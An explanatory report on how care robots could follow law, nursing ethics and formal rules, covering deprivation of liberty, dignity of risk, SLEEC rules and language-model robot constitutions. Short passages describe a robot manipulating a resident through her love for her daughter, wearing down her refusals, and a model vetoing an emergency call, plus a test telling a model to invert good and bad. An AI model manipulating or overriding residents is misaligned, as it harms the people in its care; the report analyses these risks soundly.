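A care home needs formal authority if its control over a resident is extensive enough to deprive her of liberty under Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights. According to *Joanne Clement KC and Zoe Gannon successful in the Supreme Court* (2026), a note from the barristers' chambers 11KBW, a deprivation of liberty requires that the person is confined to a restricted space for a material time, that she has not validly consented, and that the state is responsible for her confinement.

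In the *Cheshire West* case of 2014, the Supreme Court adopted what lawyers called an acid test for the first of these. The test was met if the person was under continuous supervision and control and was not free to leave, even if she was happy there. On 2 June 2026 seven judges unanimously overruled that decision, as Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West* (2026) reports. According to a barristers' summary, 39 Essex Chambers (2026), the court thought the acid test was wrong and had departed from European case law. *AGNI* (2026), a note written for judges on the day of the ruling, says courts must now look at the person's concrete situation and consider the whole range of factors, including the type of accommodation.

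The court also changed the law on consent by accepting that people without mental capacity can validly consent to their confinement. Hall (2026) explains in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* that the case arose from a proposed code of practice for Northern Ireland, under which they could consent by expressing their wishes and feelings. The law firm Mishcon de Reya writes in *Beyond Capacity* (2026) that valid consent can't be reduced to a "bright-line capacity question".

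Opinion on the ruling is divided. It gives weight to what people with dementia or learning disabilities say about where they live, which the old test treated as irrelevant. But people who count as consenting may lose the independent check and the way to challenge the arrangement that come with an authorisation. Three charities that took part in the case called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*.

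A value-sensing robot could make the charities' worry more serious. Suppose Ruth's memory gets much worse and the home fits a keypad lock to the front door. Her robot has a year of data suggesting that she likes company and rarely asks to go out. The home might offer this as evidence that she consents to living behind a locked door. But low expectations or fear of a carer could explain the data equally well. The robot's record would look objective but could be wrong for the people who most need an independent check.

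The ruling also makes the law harder to program. Software could attempt the old test by checking whether someone always watches Ruth and whether she can open the front door. It can't do the same for the new test, which involves a whole range of factors and an inquiry into her thoughts and feelings. A developer couldn't simply load the official guidance either. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Unofficial update to MCA Codes updated* points out that the Act's two codes of practice date from 2007 and 2009, the government has never updated them, and both are significantly out of date, although anyone acting professionally must still have regard to them.

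### Dignity of risk in Australia

In 1972 the American disability advocate Robert Perske argued that overprotecting people with intellectual disabilities demeans them and denies them what he called the "dignity of risk". In aged care, the phrase now refers to the principle that people receiving care are entitled to take reasonable risks they choose for themselves.

Australia put the idea into law with the Federal Register of Legislation's *Aged Care Act 2024* (2024), which came into force on 1 November 2025 and contains a Statement of Rights. The Australian Department of Health's leaflet *The new Statement of Rights* (2025) states that older people have the right to control how they live, "even if there is some personal risk", and to get support in making such decisions if they need it. The Aged Care Quality and Safety Commission's *Statement of Rights*, a poster for care homes, adds that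 others should respect their decisions and not merely accept them.

Suppose Ruth wants to walk to the garden without her frame. In England, if she has the capacity to decide, staff couldn't force her to use it, but they might do nothing more to help her. The Australian rights suggest more active help. Staff could explain the risk, clear the path and perhaps have the robot follow at a distance she is happy with. A home that did this would also have a strong defence if she fell and sued, because it would have taken reasonable care while respecting her choice. Dignity of risk and duty of care therefore conflict less often than cautious managers think.

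The rights have limits. "Some personal risk" is vague, and "personal" implies that Ruth may not endanger other people, for instance by smoking in bed. The Act also does not make the rights enforceable in court, so she couldn't go to court simply because the home had ignored the Statement. Providers must have ways to ensure they act in line with the rights, and the Australian Department of Health's *Guide to Aged Care Law* tells people to contact the Complaints Commissioner if they think a provider has failed to do so.

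Restraint has firmer rules. Catholic Healthcare's *Statement of Rights* reproduces a note to the rights that refers to the conditions providers must meet before using restrictive practices. Australian law defines a restrictive practice as one that has the effect of restricting someone's rights or freedom of movement, so a robot parked in a doorway could count, whatever its designers intended. Except in emergencies, a provider generally needs informed consent and must have tried alternatives first. It may use a restrictive practice only as a last resort against harm, in the least restrictive form and for the shortest time.

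### Best interests or will and preferences?

Article 12 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life. Governments must provide the support people need to use that capacity, with safeguards that respect each person's "rights, will and preferences". The phrase "best interests" does not appear in the article.

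In 2014, the committee that monitors the treaty concluded that nobody should decide for a disabled adult on the basis of her best interests. It said that if real efforts to find out what she wants have failed, others should act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences. It also rejected tests of decision-making ability like the one in the English Act, because it considered them discriminatory against disabled people. The committee's interpretation doesn't bind governments, and Australia declared when it joined the treaty that it may still allow others to decide for someone as a last resort, with safeguards.

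History supports the committee's position. Doctors, relatives and institutions have often used "best interests" to mean whatever they thought sensible, and a person has little control over her life if others can overrule her decisions whenever they disagree. The main reply is that someone who can't weigh information may want something disastrous for reasons she would once have rejected, or may be repeating what a dishonest relative has told her. It is hard to see how refusing to protect her in those cases would treat her as an equal.

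In practice, the two approaches can lead to the same decision. In 2015 an English judge had to decide whether surgeons should amputate the foot of a 73-year-old man, Mr B, who would soon die of an infection without the operation. He had a long-standing mental illness, lacked capacity and fiercely opposed the amputation. The judge visited him in hospital, then ruled that forcing the operation on him was not in his best interests, largely because of his own wishes, feelings, beliefs and values. A judge using the committee's approach would probably have reached the same result.

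The approaches lead to different decisions when the judge finds a person's wishes important but outweighed. Victoria's Guardianship and Administration Act 2019 falls between them. A guardian must follow the person's will and preferences, and may override them only if necessary to prevent serious harm. This seems better than an unrestricted best-interests test because the guardian has to name the harm. It also gives a robot's designers a more definite standard to work with, although people still have to decide what counts as serious.

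The phrase "will and preferences" is also difficult to apply because the two can conflict. A person's will is usually taken to mean her settled commitments, and her preferences what she wants now. Ruth, for example, may have been a vegetarian for 50 years and now reach for her neighbour's sausages. A robot that relied on a value priority list built up over months would favour her will, while one that learned mainly from last week's behaviour would favour her preferences. The treaty has no rule for which should take priority. A designer who sets how quickly the robot discards old evidence is therefore choosing between them, probably without knowing it.

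### What nursing codes add

Professional codes cover many matters that courts rarely address, including how to speak to Ruth and what to keep confidential. *The ICN Code of Ethics for Nurses* (International Council of Nurses, 2021), the most widely shared of these codes, requires nurses to give people accurate and understandable information on which to base consent, respect their right to refuse treatment, and keep personal information confidential. It also covers care robots by name. Nurses who use them must make sure that care stays person-centred and that the devices "support and do not replace human relationships".

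This instruction is hard to follow in practice. When a robot brings Ruth her tablets, it replaces a nurse's evening visit. If the nurse uses the time to sit with a resident who is upset, the robot has supported human relationships in the home as a whole, but not necessarily Ruth's. Nurses also rarely choose the equipment or set staffing levels. The code partly accounts for this by suggesting that they take part in companies' technology development and report the risks they see.

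The American Nurses Association's 2025 code is more explicit about pressure. Under its *Provision 1*, patients may accept or refuse treatment "without undue influence, duress, deception, manipulation, coercion, or prejudice". Deception and manipulation are especially relevant to a robot that senses values, because knowing what someone cares about makes it easier to manipulate her. If the robot has learned that Ruth would do anything for her daughter, it could get her to take her tablets by saying that her daughter will be upset if she doesn't. That might be false, and even if it were true, the robot would be using Ruth's love for her daughter to overcome her refusal. The same knowledge has a legitimate use when a patient lacks capacity, since under the code, those deciding for her should rely on her previously expressed wishes and known values.

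Under the American Nurses Association's *Provision 3*, nurses should distinguish information that matters clinically from personal information that they needn't share. A robot would have to sort what it knows about Ruth in the same way. It should tell the night nurse that Ruth likes people to knock, but not that she finds her son-in-law tiresome. Nurses must sometimes report abuse, neglect or infectious disease, but they should be open with patients about this. A robot with similar duties should therefore tell Ruth in advance what it will pass on, because she may otherwise confide in it as if it were a friend.

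*Provision 7* of the American Nurses Association's code discusses AI but not robots. It warns that AI may cause harm and says that AI should complement the relational side of nursing. It also asks nurses to keep considering whether people can withdraw permission to use their data or have the data removed. For Ruth, this would mean she could have her list of values deleted and perhaps start again with a robot that has no information about her.

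Australian nurses follow two codes. According to the Nursing and Midwifery Board of Australia's *Professional standards*, the international code has been the code of ethics for all of them since March 2018, so its sentence about care robots applies in Australia. The Board's own code of conduct, which dates from the same month, contains nothing specific about robots, but it requires informed consent, confidentiality, and openness with people harmed by care.

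More recent guidance covers AI. *Meeting your professional obligations when using Artificial Intelligence in healthcare*, from Ahpra, the Australian agency that registers health workers, holds practitioners responsible for safe care whatever technology they use. They must apply human judgement to any AI output, understand the system's limits, and get informed consent before putting patients' data into it. The Australian College of Nursing's *ACN Position Statement* goes further, stating that nurses "must always remain the decision maker".

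Taken literally, that would rule out the robot that Poulsen and Burmeister propose, which is meant to decide on the spot. If a nurse had to approve every knock on a door, the robot would save her little work. A looser interpretation seems workable, in which the nurse decides in advance what the robot may settle alone, checks what it has done and handles everything else. But Ahpra's guidance was mainly about tools such as software that writes up consultations, where a human can read the output before anything happens to the patient. Nobody can check a robot's decision to open a door before it acts. Regulators haven't said whether approval in advance would be enough.

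Meadowlands Media's *ANA Calls for Nurse-Led Guardrails on AI in Healthcare* reports that in May 2026 the American Nurses Association called for nurses to lead in setting limits on AI, partly because accountability was unclear. After companies began using "AI nurses" to phone patients recovering from surgery, Oregon passed a law requiring nurses to be human, according to HCN's *Overview and Summary*.

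No single nursing code could simply be loaded into a robot. Gioiello and colleagues (2026) compared the codes of 22 European Union countries with the European and international ones. They identified 14 themes, but found that the national codes differ in emphasis because they grew out of different societies and legal systems. The codes are also written for nurses, and many of the people who wash and dress residents are care assistants with no nursing registration, so a home would have to decide which standard its robot should meet. The nurses' standard is the safer choice, because Ruth has the same interest in honesty and confidentiality whoever brings her tablets.

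### Bright lines, thresholds and open standards

These requirements differ in how much judgement they need, which affects how a machine could follow them. A bright line forbids or requires a specific act, such as by forbidding restraint without authority. A threshold applies once something reaches a certain level, such as when harm is serious and imminent. An open standard, such as "reasonable" or "best interests", requires people to judge what it means in each case.

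A one-word change in a legal threshold can determine whether a robot may report a health problem. Until 2014, Australia's federal privacy law generally allowed an organisation to disclose personal information to prevent a threat to someone's health only if the threat was both serious and imminent. Parliament then removed "imminent". Ruth has diabetes, and a sore on her foot could lead to an amputation over several weeks. That threat might have failed the old test but could well pass the new one. A robot programmed with the old wording would wait too long to report the sore.

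| Kind | Requirement | At Ruth's door or in her room | How a machine could follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright line | No restraint without authority | It doesn't hold her, block her way or move her frame out of reach | Check for a recorded authorisation, and stop if there is none |
| Bright line | No treatment against a capable refusal | It never forces the tablets on her or hides them in her food | Treat "no" as final for that action, and tell a nurse |
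| Bright line | No deception about care | It doesn't tell her that the tablets are sweets | Block statements that contradict her care record |
| Threshold | Get help if serious harm is likely or imminent | It calls a nurse when she doesn't answer | Estimate the risk and compare it with a level that people have set |
| Threshold | Disclose private information only to prevent serious harm | It reports the sore, but not the quarrel with her son-in-law | Match what it sees to an agreed list, and ask a nurse about the rest |
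| Open standard | Take reasonable care | It follows her to the garden or stays behind | Follow a plan that staff have agreed with her |
| Open standard | Act in her best interests, or on her will and preferences | Someone decides whether she should have a bath she doesn't want | Supply what it knows about her values, and leave the decision to people |
| Open standard | Obtain valid consent to confinement | Someone decides whether she accepts the locked front door | Record what she says, and draw no conclusion from it |

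Even the bright-line rules depend on open standards. A robot can check that a nurse has authorised restraint, but not whether she was right to think it proportionate. It can follow the rule about refusals only if someone has settled whether Ruth has the capacity to refuse. The Mental Capacity Act gives designers unusually clear help here by presuming capacity. The robot can treat every refusal as valid and pass any doubts to a person, without judging her capacity itself.

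## How can duties and laws be built in as limits on the robot?

A nurse can follow an instruction to "take reasonable care", but a robot's software needs rules it can check. The most developed approach is to write SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules, which take the form "when X do Y, unless Z". Another approach uses a language model to judge whether an action would break any of a list of rules written in ordinary English.

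### Writing a rule

Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, set out the SLEEC method using a planned robot that helps people dress at home. The robot has cameras, voice recognition, a touch screen, a link to the user's smartwatch, and control of the lights and curtains. The people writing its rules go through five stages:

1. They choose the principles that matter for the job, such as autonomy, privacy and avoiding harm, from sources including moral philosophy, law, professional codes and local custom.
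2. They connect each principle to something the robot can do. A robot can't act on "autonomy", so they pick a concrete stand-in, such as getting the user's consent, and link it to voice recognition. From these links they write simple default rules.
3. They look for ways in which each default rule could damage one of the principles.
4. Where two principles conflict, they decide which matters more in that situation and add a hedge clause, the "unless" part of the rule.
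5. They label the rule, note which principles it helps and harms, and return to the third stage in case the new clause has caused a new problem.

Townsend and colleagues want users, carers, health workers, lawyers, ethicists and developers to set these limits together. Developers have to be involved because a robot can't follow a rule about distress if it can't detect distress. The discussion can also affect the design. For example, the dressing robot can call for help by voice alone, since the user may be undressed.

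Their main example starts with a default rule that respects autonomy: when the user tells the robot to open the curtains, it opens them. Someone then points out that she may be undressed, so the group adds a clause that in that case the robot leaves the curtains closed and tells her why. But being refused could upset her badly, so they add another clause that the robot opens the curtains after all if she is highly distressed.

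The finished rule is better than the default, but it might not suit Ruth. It is her window, and she may not care who sees her from the car park. Under this rule, she can get the curtains opened while she is undressed only by becoming very upset, and the robot should not teach her to do that. The group could add a clause for residents who have said they don't mind being seen. They could also look for an option that avoids the conflict. Townsend and colleagues mention that opening the curtains at night with the lights off would not expose her. This robot controls the lights, so it could offer to switch them off first.

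Townsend and colleagues accept that no list of exceptions is ever complete, and suggest that the group stop when more work would no longer make it more confident in the rule. That is sensible, but the result then depends heavily on who is in the group, because five engineers may feel confident long before a night nurse would.

### What "unless" means

Before software can apply the curtain rule, someone has to decide what "unless" means. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, use the example "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome". This means that Ana attends if she isn't in Rome. Most people would also take it to mean that she stays away if she is, but the speaker could add, without contradiction, that she may join remotely from Rome. Troquard and colleagues, following the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, therefore interpret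 "unless" as "if not". The words "in which case" then introduce what to do when the exception holds.

The stronger interpretation would make the curtain rule contradict itself. The first "unless" would forbid opening the curtains whenever the user was undressed, and the second would require it if she was also highly distressed. With the weaker one, the rule becomes three statements, and no more than one can apply at a time:

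(a ∧ d → o) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o)

Here *a* means the user asks, *d* means she is dressed and *h* means she is highly distressed. The robot's possible duties are *o* (to open the curtains), *n* (not to open them) and *s* (to explain why). The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and → means "if … then". If Ruth asks while she is undressed but calm, only the middle statement applies, so the robot keeps the curtains closed and explains why.

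Researchers differ on how to interpret a rule with several exceptions. Troquard and colleagues treat the second exception as an exception to the first, so it counts only if the first also holds. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) instead let the last exception that holds decide, whether or not the earlier ones do. Both approaches give the same results for the curtains, because the robot opens them for a dressed user either way, but for other rules the choice can determine whether a patient in pain gets a nurse.

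### Finding rules that clash

Two sensible rules can be impossible to obey together. Calinescu and colleagues give an example from a prototype home robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. One rule tells the robot to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Another tells it to call within four minutes of finding the user on the floor, but not to call during those four minutes if she doesn't agree. The rules conflict if the alarm sounds just as the robot finds her on the floor and she doesn't agree to a call.

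Suppose Ruth falls at noon and refuses help, so the robot may not call anyone until 12:04. At 12:01 the smoke alarm goes off, which means the robot must call by 12:03. No robot could obey both rules.

Software can find such clashes by translating the rules into a mathematical model and searching for a sequence of events in which the robot can't obey them all. One set of tools compares rules in pairs. Another checks all the rules together, along with a list of things the robot must never do and things it must always be able to do. The second set can expose a worse fault in the rule about falls. An unconscious person can't consent, so the robot would never call for help for the people who needed it most.

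Calinescu and colleagues repair the rule in two ways. They apply the ban only if the person is responsive, so the robot must be able to ask "Are you okay?" and recognise whether it gets an answer. They also cut the ban to one minute, which leaves time to call after a smoke alarm. After that minute, however, the rule no longer stops the robot from calling against Ruth's wishes. An exception for fires would have removed the clash and left her refusal intact. Calinescu and colleagues present the shorter ban as only one possible solution.

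These tools find only the problems people have equipped them to find. Someone has to specify, for example, that a robot can't open and close the same door at once. Similarly, a program will flag a rule that makes the robot abandon unconscious people only if someone has listed helping them among the things the robot must be able to do.

### Running the rules on a robot

A robot can still break a good set of rules, so some researchers add runtime enforcement, which is software that watches a running system and changes its behaviour when a rule requires it. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, built a version for SLEEC rules called SLEEC@run.time. Their example is a robot that helps people with diabetes to exercise and eat properly in a rehabilitation centre. The software has three main parts:

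- **The monitor** collects information from the robot's sensors and turns it into the conditions that the rules use, such as "the user is not exercising".
- **The enforcer** applies the rules to those conditions and works out what the robot must do.
- **The executor** turns that duty into tasks and sends them to the robot's own control software, which carries them out in place of whatever it had planned.

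The rules are in a separate file, so people can change them even while the robot is working, without rewriting its other software. The rest of the robot's planning stays the same.

The team wrote nine rules. Under one, the robot shares a patient's medical data with someone who asks only if the patient has consented and the person is authorised. Otherwise, it refuses and explains why. Under another, when a patient asks for food between meals, the robot explains why she can't eat yet, but if her blood sugar is low, it gives her an approved snack and informs the nurse.

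De Sanctis and colleagues then generated 750 test cases with random values for the conditions. The software gave the response the rules required in every case, with an average delay of 76.1 milliseconds and a maximum of 104. Evaluating the rules took less than two milliseconds of this on average, and most of the rest went on passing messages and preparing data. With much larger artificial sets of rules, the time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. But a care robot is unlikely to need hundreds of clauses, so speed doesn't seem to be an obstacle.

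The perfect score shows that the software follows its rules, but the test didn't measure whether the rules are good. The test program also told the monitor whether conditions such as "the user cares about privacy" were true, which in one rule determines whether the robot must close the door before a training session. A real robot would have to find this out itself, and would sometimes get it wrong. The team tried one rule on a humanoid robot called ARI, which showed the exercises and asked the user how to proceed, but that prototype couldn't yet handle the rules' time limits.

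Four academic computer scientists, all of whom had published on SLEEC methods, reviewed the nine rules. They improved them, for example by adding a rule that the robot should encourage patients who complain of being tired, unless those patients have said they prefer to exercise in silence. But the reviewers included no nurses, lawyers or patients, although Townsend and colleagues' method calls for people like them.

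### A patient in pain

The rule for exercise sessions shows what a nurse might have noticed. When the patient isn't exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise,

1. unless she did fewer repetitions than expected, in which case it encourages her,
2. unless it has already encouraged her, in which case it asks on its screen how she wants to continue,
3. unless she has physical problems resulting from the exercises, in which case it tells her that the session is suspended and alerts a nurse.

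De Sanctis and colleagues nest these exceptions, as Troquard and colleagues do. Suppose a patient stops after six of her ten repetitions because her knee hurts, and the robot hasn't encouraged her yet. The first exception holds but the second doesn't, so the software checks no further and the robot encourages her to finish. The robot may already have detected her pain, but the rule doesn't use that information at this point.

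With nesting, a patient who is in pain gets a nurse in only one of four situations:

| Too few repetitions? | Already encouraged? | What the robot does if exceptions are nested | What it does if the last true exception decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Suspends the session and alerts a nurse | Suspends the session and alerts a nurse |
| Yes | No | Encourages her | Suspends the session and alerts a nurse |
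| No | Yes | Shows the next exercise | Suspends the session and alerts a nurse |
| No | No | Shows the next exercise | Suspends the session and alerts a nurse |

De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order to make the robot respond in proportion, so that it doesn't interrupt sessions unnecessarily and can distinguish a patient who has lost motivation from one with a physical problem. They also say the robot's ordinary control software, not the SLEEC rules, should deal with severe physical problems.

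The first part of this defence is reasonable if the robot doesn't know why the patient has stopped. But the third exception concerns a problem the robot has already detected, so encouraging her can't help it find out why she stopped. The harm in the second row may be brief, because after encouraging her, the robot will alert a nurse if she is still in pain and short of her target. The last two rows are worse, because a patient who completes every set despite the pain will keep getting new exercises.

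The second part could work, but only if the control software has priority in emergencies. As described, the enforcer's tasks replace the ones the robot had planned. If the control software had decided to fetch a nurse and the enforcer then required the robot to encourage the patient, the robot might do that instead of fetching the nurse.

None of the 750 tests could have revealed this, because they compared the robot's responses with the same nested version of the rules. A nurse could have found it in a few minutes, because the three exceptions allow only eight situations when the patient isn't exercising.

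The mealtime rule has the same structure, and it could matter to someone with diabetes, like Ruth. If the patient isn't ready to eat, the robot reminds her. The rule then lists three exceptions in order: she is asleep, she is in the dreaming stage of sleep, or she is at risk of dangerously low blood sugar, in which case the robot alerts a nurse. If each exception applies only within the one before it, a patient who is at risk but awake gets only a reminder to eat.

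A designer could easily make this mistake at Ruth's door by writing: "Knock and wait, unless the resident likes people to come straight in, in which case enter, unless she hasn't answered for two minutes, in which case call a nurse." Because the second exception is nested inside the first, the robot calls a nurse only for residents who like people to come straight in. If a resident who values her privacy has fallen and can't answer, the robot keeps knocking. Swapping the two exceptions doesn't help, because the robot would then consider the resident's preference only after two minutes without an answer. It is safer to give the emergency its own rule, which applies whatever the resident prefers.

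### Words with blurred edges

The rules also contain words such as "undressed" and "highly distressed", which have no exact boundary. Sometimes a designer can choose a boundary. In SLEEC@run.time, a room is "too warm" at 26°C, which is arbitrary but does little harm. Choosing a number for distress is much harder.

Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, propose using fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, on a scale from 0 to 1. For "dressed", the user scores each kind of clothing by how dressed it makes her feel and sets the total that counts as enough. In their example, the threshold is 0.8, a top scores 0.4, and trousers or a skirt score 0.5. A top with trousers comes to 0.9, so she is dressed, but a top alone is not enough. A second pair of socks adds nothing. This suits a value-sensing robot well because the user sets the numbers. If Ruth is happy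 for people to see her in her nightdress, she can score it 0.8 so that it counts as dressed on its own.

For distress, the robot uses the person's age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature. It works out how well the readings fit each of a set of rules, such as "if she is old and all three readings are high, distress is high", then takes a weighted average:

distress = sum of (w × D) ÷ sum of w

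Here D is a rule's distress level (0.2 for low, 0.5 for medium and 0.8 for high) and w is how well the readings fit that rule. If Ruth's readings fit a medium rule with weight 0.55 and a high rule with weight 0.45, her score is 0.55 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.635. Assadi and Inverardi's example has the same score, and the robot opens the curtains because the score is above their cut-off of 0.6. The robot would therefore count Ruth as highly distressed, even though her readings fit medium distress slightly better.

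The choice of measurements is a bigger problem than the formula. A fever raises both temperature and heart rate, so the robot might open Ruth's curtains because she has flu. Many older people take beta blockers, which can keep their heart rate down however upset they are. Assadi and Inverardi worked through one case and didn't test the method on people. The method also still needs a sharp threshold, because the robot keeps the curtains closed at 0.59 and opens them at 0.61. Fuzzy logic lets the robot combine more evidence before applying the threshold, but someone still has to decide where to set it.

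### Rules that adapt to the person

Calinescu and colleagues describe several open problems. Principles such as dignity are hard to turn into rules for a particular machine, and people may never agree on which values should take priority. Engineers can miss the subtleties of a norm, and lawyers and ethicists may ask for things that no robot can do. The difference in timescales is also a problem, because a person's consent may last for weeks but a robot updates its picture of the world many times a second.

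Nobody knows a user's preferences until a value-sensing robot meets her, so its behaviour has to change afterwards without losing the guarantees that came from checking the rules in advance. This is the most important problem for such a robot, and Calinescu and colleagues consider it unsolved.

Separating rules from preferences may be part of the answer. De Sanctis, Inverardi and Pelliccione (2024), in *Engineering Digital Systems for Humanity*, distinguish "hard ethics", which the law defines for everyone, from "soft ethics", which consists of personal preferences. A SLEEC rule can include both by making the preference one of its conditions, as the rule about closing the door for users who care about privacy already does. Designers can check such a rule in advance for people who care about privacy and people who don't. If the robot later revises its estimate of whether Ruth cares about privacy,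 it only switches from one checked case to another, so nobody has to check the rule again.

This works only for preferences that somebody foresaw. If Ruth wants the door closed when her daughter phones but open when her son does, staff may have to write a new rule. SLEEC@run.time lets them upload one while the robot is working, but they would first need to check it against all the other rules. Letting the robot write and install such rules by itself would be unwise, because a wrong guess about Ruth could then change the limits meant to protect her from such errors.

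### Robot constitutions

Language models offer a way to handle situations that no rule covers. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes work at Google DeepMind on robot constitutions, which are lists of rules in plain English. The model receives the constitution, a picture of the scene and a proposed action, and outputs whether the action would break any of the rules, along with a reason, the relevant rule and a suggested correction. When the proposed action was to leave a kitchen with the stove on, the model cited a rule about fire hazards and suggested turning the stove off first.

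The team generated many of its constitutions automatically. An AI model took an ordinary photograph of a home or office and suggested a change that would make the scene riskier, such as adding a small child next to the robot. A second model edited the picture. The first model then wrote good and bad instructions for the new scene, along with rules to prevent the bad ones. Other steps merged the rules and amended them by looking for cases where each rule would go wrong. For example, Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being would stop a robot performing life-saving surgery, so an amendment requires the robot to minimise harm. This process is much like the cycle in which Townsend and colleagues' group adds hedge clauses, except that a language model does the group's work.

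One generated constitution requires the robot to obtain consent before any action. Applied literally, this rule would leave Ruth on the floor if she were unconscious, as the faulty rule about falls would. A good language model would probably interpret the rule as not covering such a case, which is the main attraction of the approach. But a model can also misinterpret rules. In a live demonstration over a video call, the model objected to cutting a banana because its constitution protected fragile objects.

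Sermanet and colleagues tested many constitutions with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, by comparing its judgements with people's. They also repeated the test after telling the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, to see how well a constitution would hold up if the model itself were compromised. These are some of the results:

| Constitution | Agreement with people | Agreement when told to swap good and bad |
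|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| A two-line "good person" constitution | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| The top-ranked one, with 128 rules | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The study's headline figure of 84.3% averages the two results for the top-ranked constitution. In normal use, that constitution improved agreement by only about four points. Even this comparison is not quite fair, because without a constitution the model had to judge whether an action was undesirable, a vaguer test than whether it breaks a rule. The two-line constitution did slightly better in normal use, but the long one helped far more when the model's own moral judgement was gone, so its value is mostly as a safeguard for that case.

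The drawback of that protection is length, since repeated amendments had expanded the 128 rules to about 298,000 characters, roughly as long as a short novel. That is too long for staff to read on a night shift, and Sermanet and colleagues note that processing it would slow the robot down. They say their constitutions are for research, not for uses that need safety guarantees.

Newer models would probably agree with people more often, but written instructions alone may not be a reliable limit. In the *RobotValues* tests, small models mostly ignored instructions that went against their defaults. Having a separate model do the checking may help. Sermanet and colleagues tested this on dangerous commands for a self-driving vehicle, in seven kinds of situation. When also prompted to reason step by step and resist manipulation, the checking model caught all the dangerous commands, even without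 a constitution. With neither those prompts nor a constitution, it judged 71.4% correctly.

### Choosing between them

| | Formal rules | Constitution applied by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| **Coverage** | Situations that someone foresaw and the robot can detect | Any situation the model can recognise, including ones nobody foresaw |
| **Predictability** | The same conditions always produce the same response | A change in the wording, the picture or the model can change the answer |
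| **Auditability** | People can list the cases and search for conflicts | People can read the rules, but can only sample how the model applies them |

A constitution is easier to read than a logical formula but harder to check. A nurse can agree with "respect the privacy of others" and still not know whether the robot will knock. With the formula for the curtains, anyone can turn it into a short table that shows what will happen in every case. The model gives a reason for each answer, which helps staff spot mistakes like the one about the banana, but even a plausible reason may not be how the model reached its answer.

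Formal rules are therefore better for requirements that need little judgement, such as calling a nurse when Ruth doesn't answer or never forcing tablets on her. They can't determine what is reasonable or in her best interests, and a language model shouldn't make the final decision on that either. The model could still detect that something is wrong and refer it to a person. For example, if Ruth started eating a bar of soap, it could have the robot fetch a nurse even though no rule covers this.

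The model should be able to add a call for help but not cancel one. If the robot is at Ruth's door and she has collapsed, the formal rule requires a call to the nurse, and she could die if the model blocked that call because she hadn't consented. A cautious designer who let the model veto any action, on the theory that a robot does no harm by doing nothing, would create this risk.

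## What should the robot do when a person refuses care or takes a risk?

A rule can stop a robot from forcing tablets on Ruth, but people still have to decide what it should do after she says no. It could accept her answer, explain why the tablets matter, ask again later, offer an alternative or call a member of staff. It has much the same options when she wants to do something risky, though different values are at stake each time:

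| What Ruth does | Reasons to go along with her | Reasons not to |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses her evening tablets | Autonomy, and comfort if they make her feel ill | Health |
| Asks for cake, which her diet forbids | Autonomy and enjoyment | Health |
| Turns off fall detection in the bathroom | Privacy and dignity | Safety, and extra work for others if she gets hurt |
| Asks the robot not to tell her daughter about a fall | Privacy and trust | Her daughter's concern for her, and possibly her safety |

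### What people want

The ACCOMPANY focus groups discussed several cases like these. *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship* (Jenkins and Draper, 2015) reports that 123 people took part in 21 groups across the UK, France and the Netherlands. The older participants were aged 62 to 95. In one scenario, a woman called Marie resists a robot that keeps urging her to move about and raise her leg so that her ulcers heal.

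Participants mostly wanted people to talk such disagreements through. Older people looked for compromises, informal carers such as relatives relied on persuasion, and professional carers preferred to negotiate, for example by letting Marie fit her exercise around her favourite television programme. If talking failed, the older people tended to think Marie's wishes should prevail, and the informal carers accepted they might have to give in, but the professionals were less willing to make concessions. Most participants didn't want the person to be able to cancel the fall alert, however. Many also doubted that a robot could persuade or negotiate, and assumed a person would do it.

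In the Swiss nursing home that Zhong and Schmiedel studied, the robot's job was to fetch residents for therapy. All the groups they interviewed agreed that if a resident refuses to go, her decision should count for more than the benefit to her health. Every group except the residents themselves also stressed that the robot should try to motivate her before accepting her refusal. The study included only five residents, so this difference could be due to chance.

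Professionals seem to favour about three attempts. Kim and colleagues set Dori a limit of three prompts, which reflects the views of care workers and medical staff rather than residents. A therapist in the Swiss study said that staff always try at least twice.

### Refused tablets

Before the robot asks Ruth again, it should find out why she refused. If she says she has already taken the tablets, it should check the record. If they make her sleepy, that is a question for her doctor. If she has skipped supper, refusing could be the safest choice, because some diabetes tablets can lower blood sugar dangerously when taken without food. In that case, the robot should fetch a nurse instead of encouraging her to take them.

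Repeated reminders are mainly useful for people who forget. *Assist-As-Needed* (2025) describes a robot for people with dementia that adapts its help with medication to what the person needs, and reports how healthy adults and people involved in dementia care judged its feedback. This is a sensible way to help someone who has lost track of what to do next, but it doesn't help with someone who understands the prompt and has decided not to take the tablet.

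Asking too often can also produce a worthless yes. Suppose Ruth doesn't want her tablets, but each time the robot asks, there is a one in five chance that she agrees just to make it go away. The probability that she has given in is

1 − 0.8ⁿ

after n requests, which is 49% after three and 89% after ten. These figures are invented, but the pattern would hold for any fixed chance of giving in. A nurse has other residents to see, which limits how often she can ask. A robot has no such limit unless someone sets one. Some participants in the ACCOMPANY groups thought its tirelessness was an advantage, and others worried that it would wear people down.

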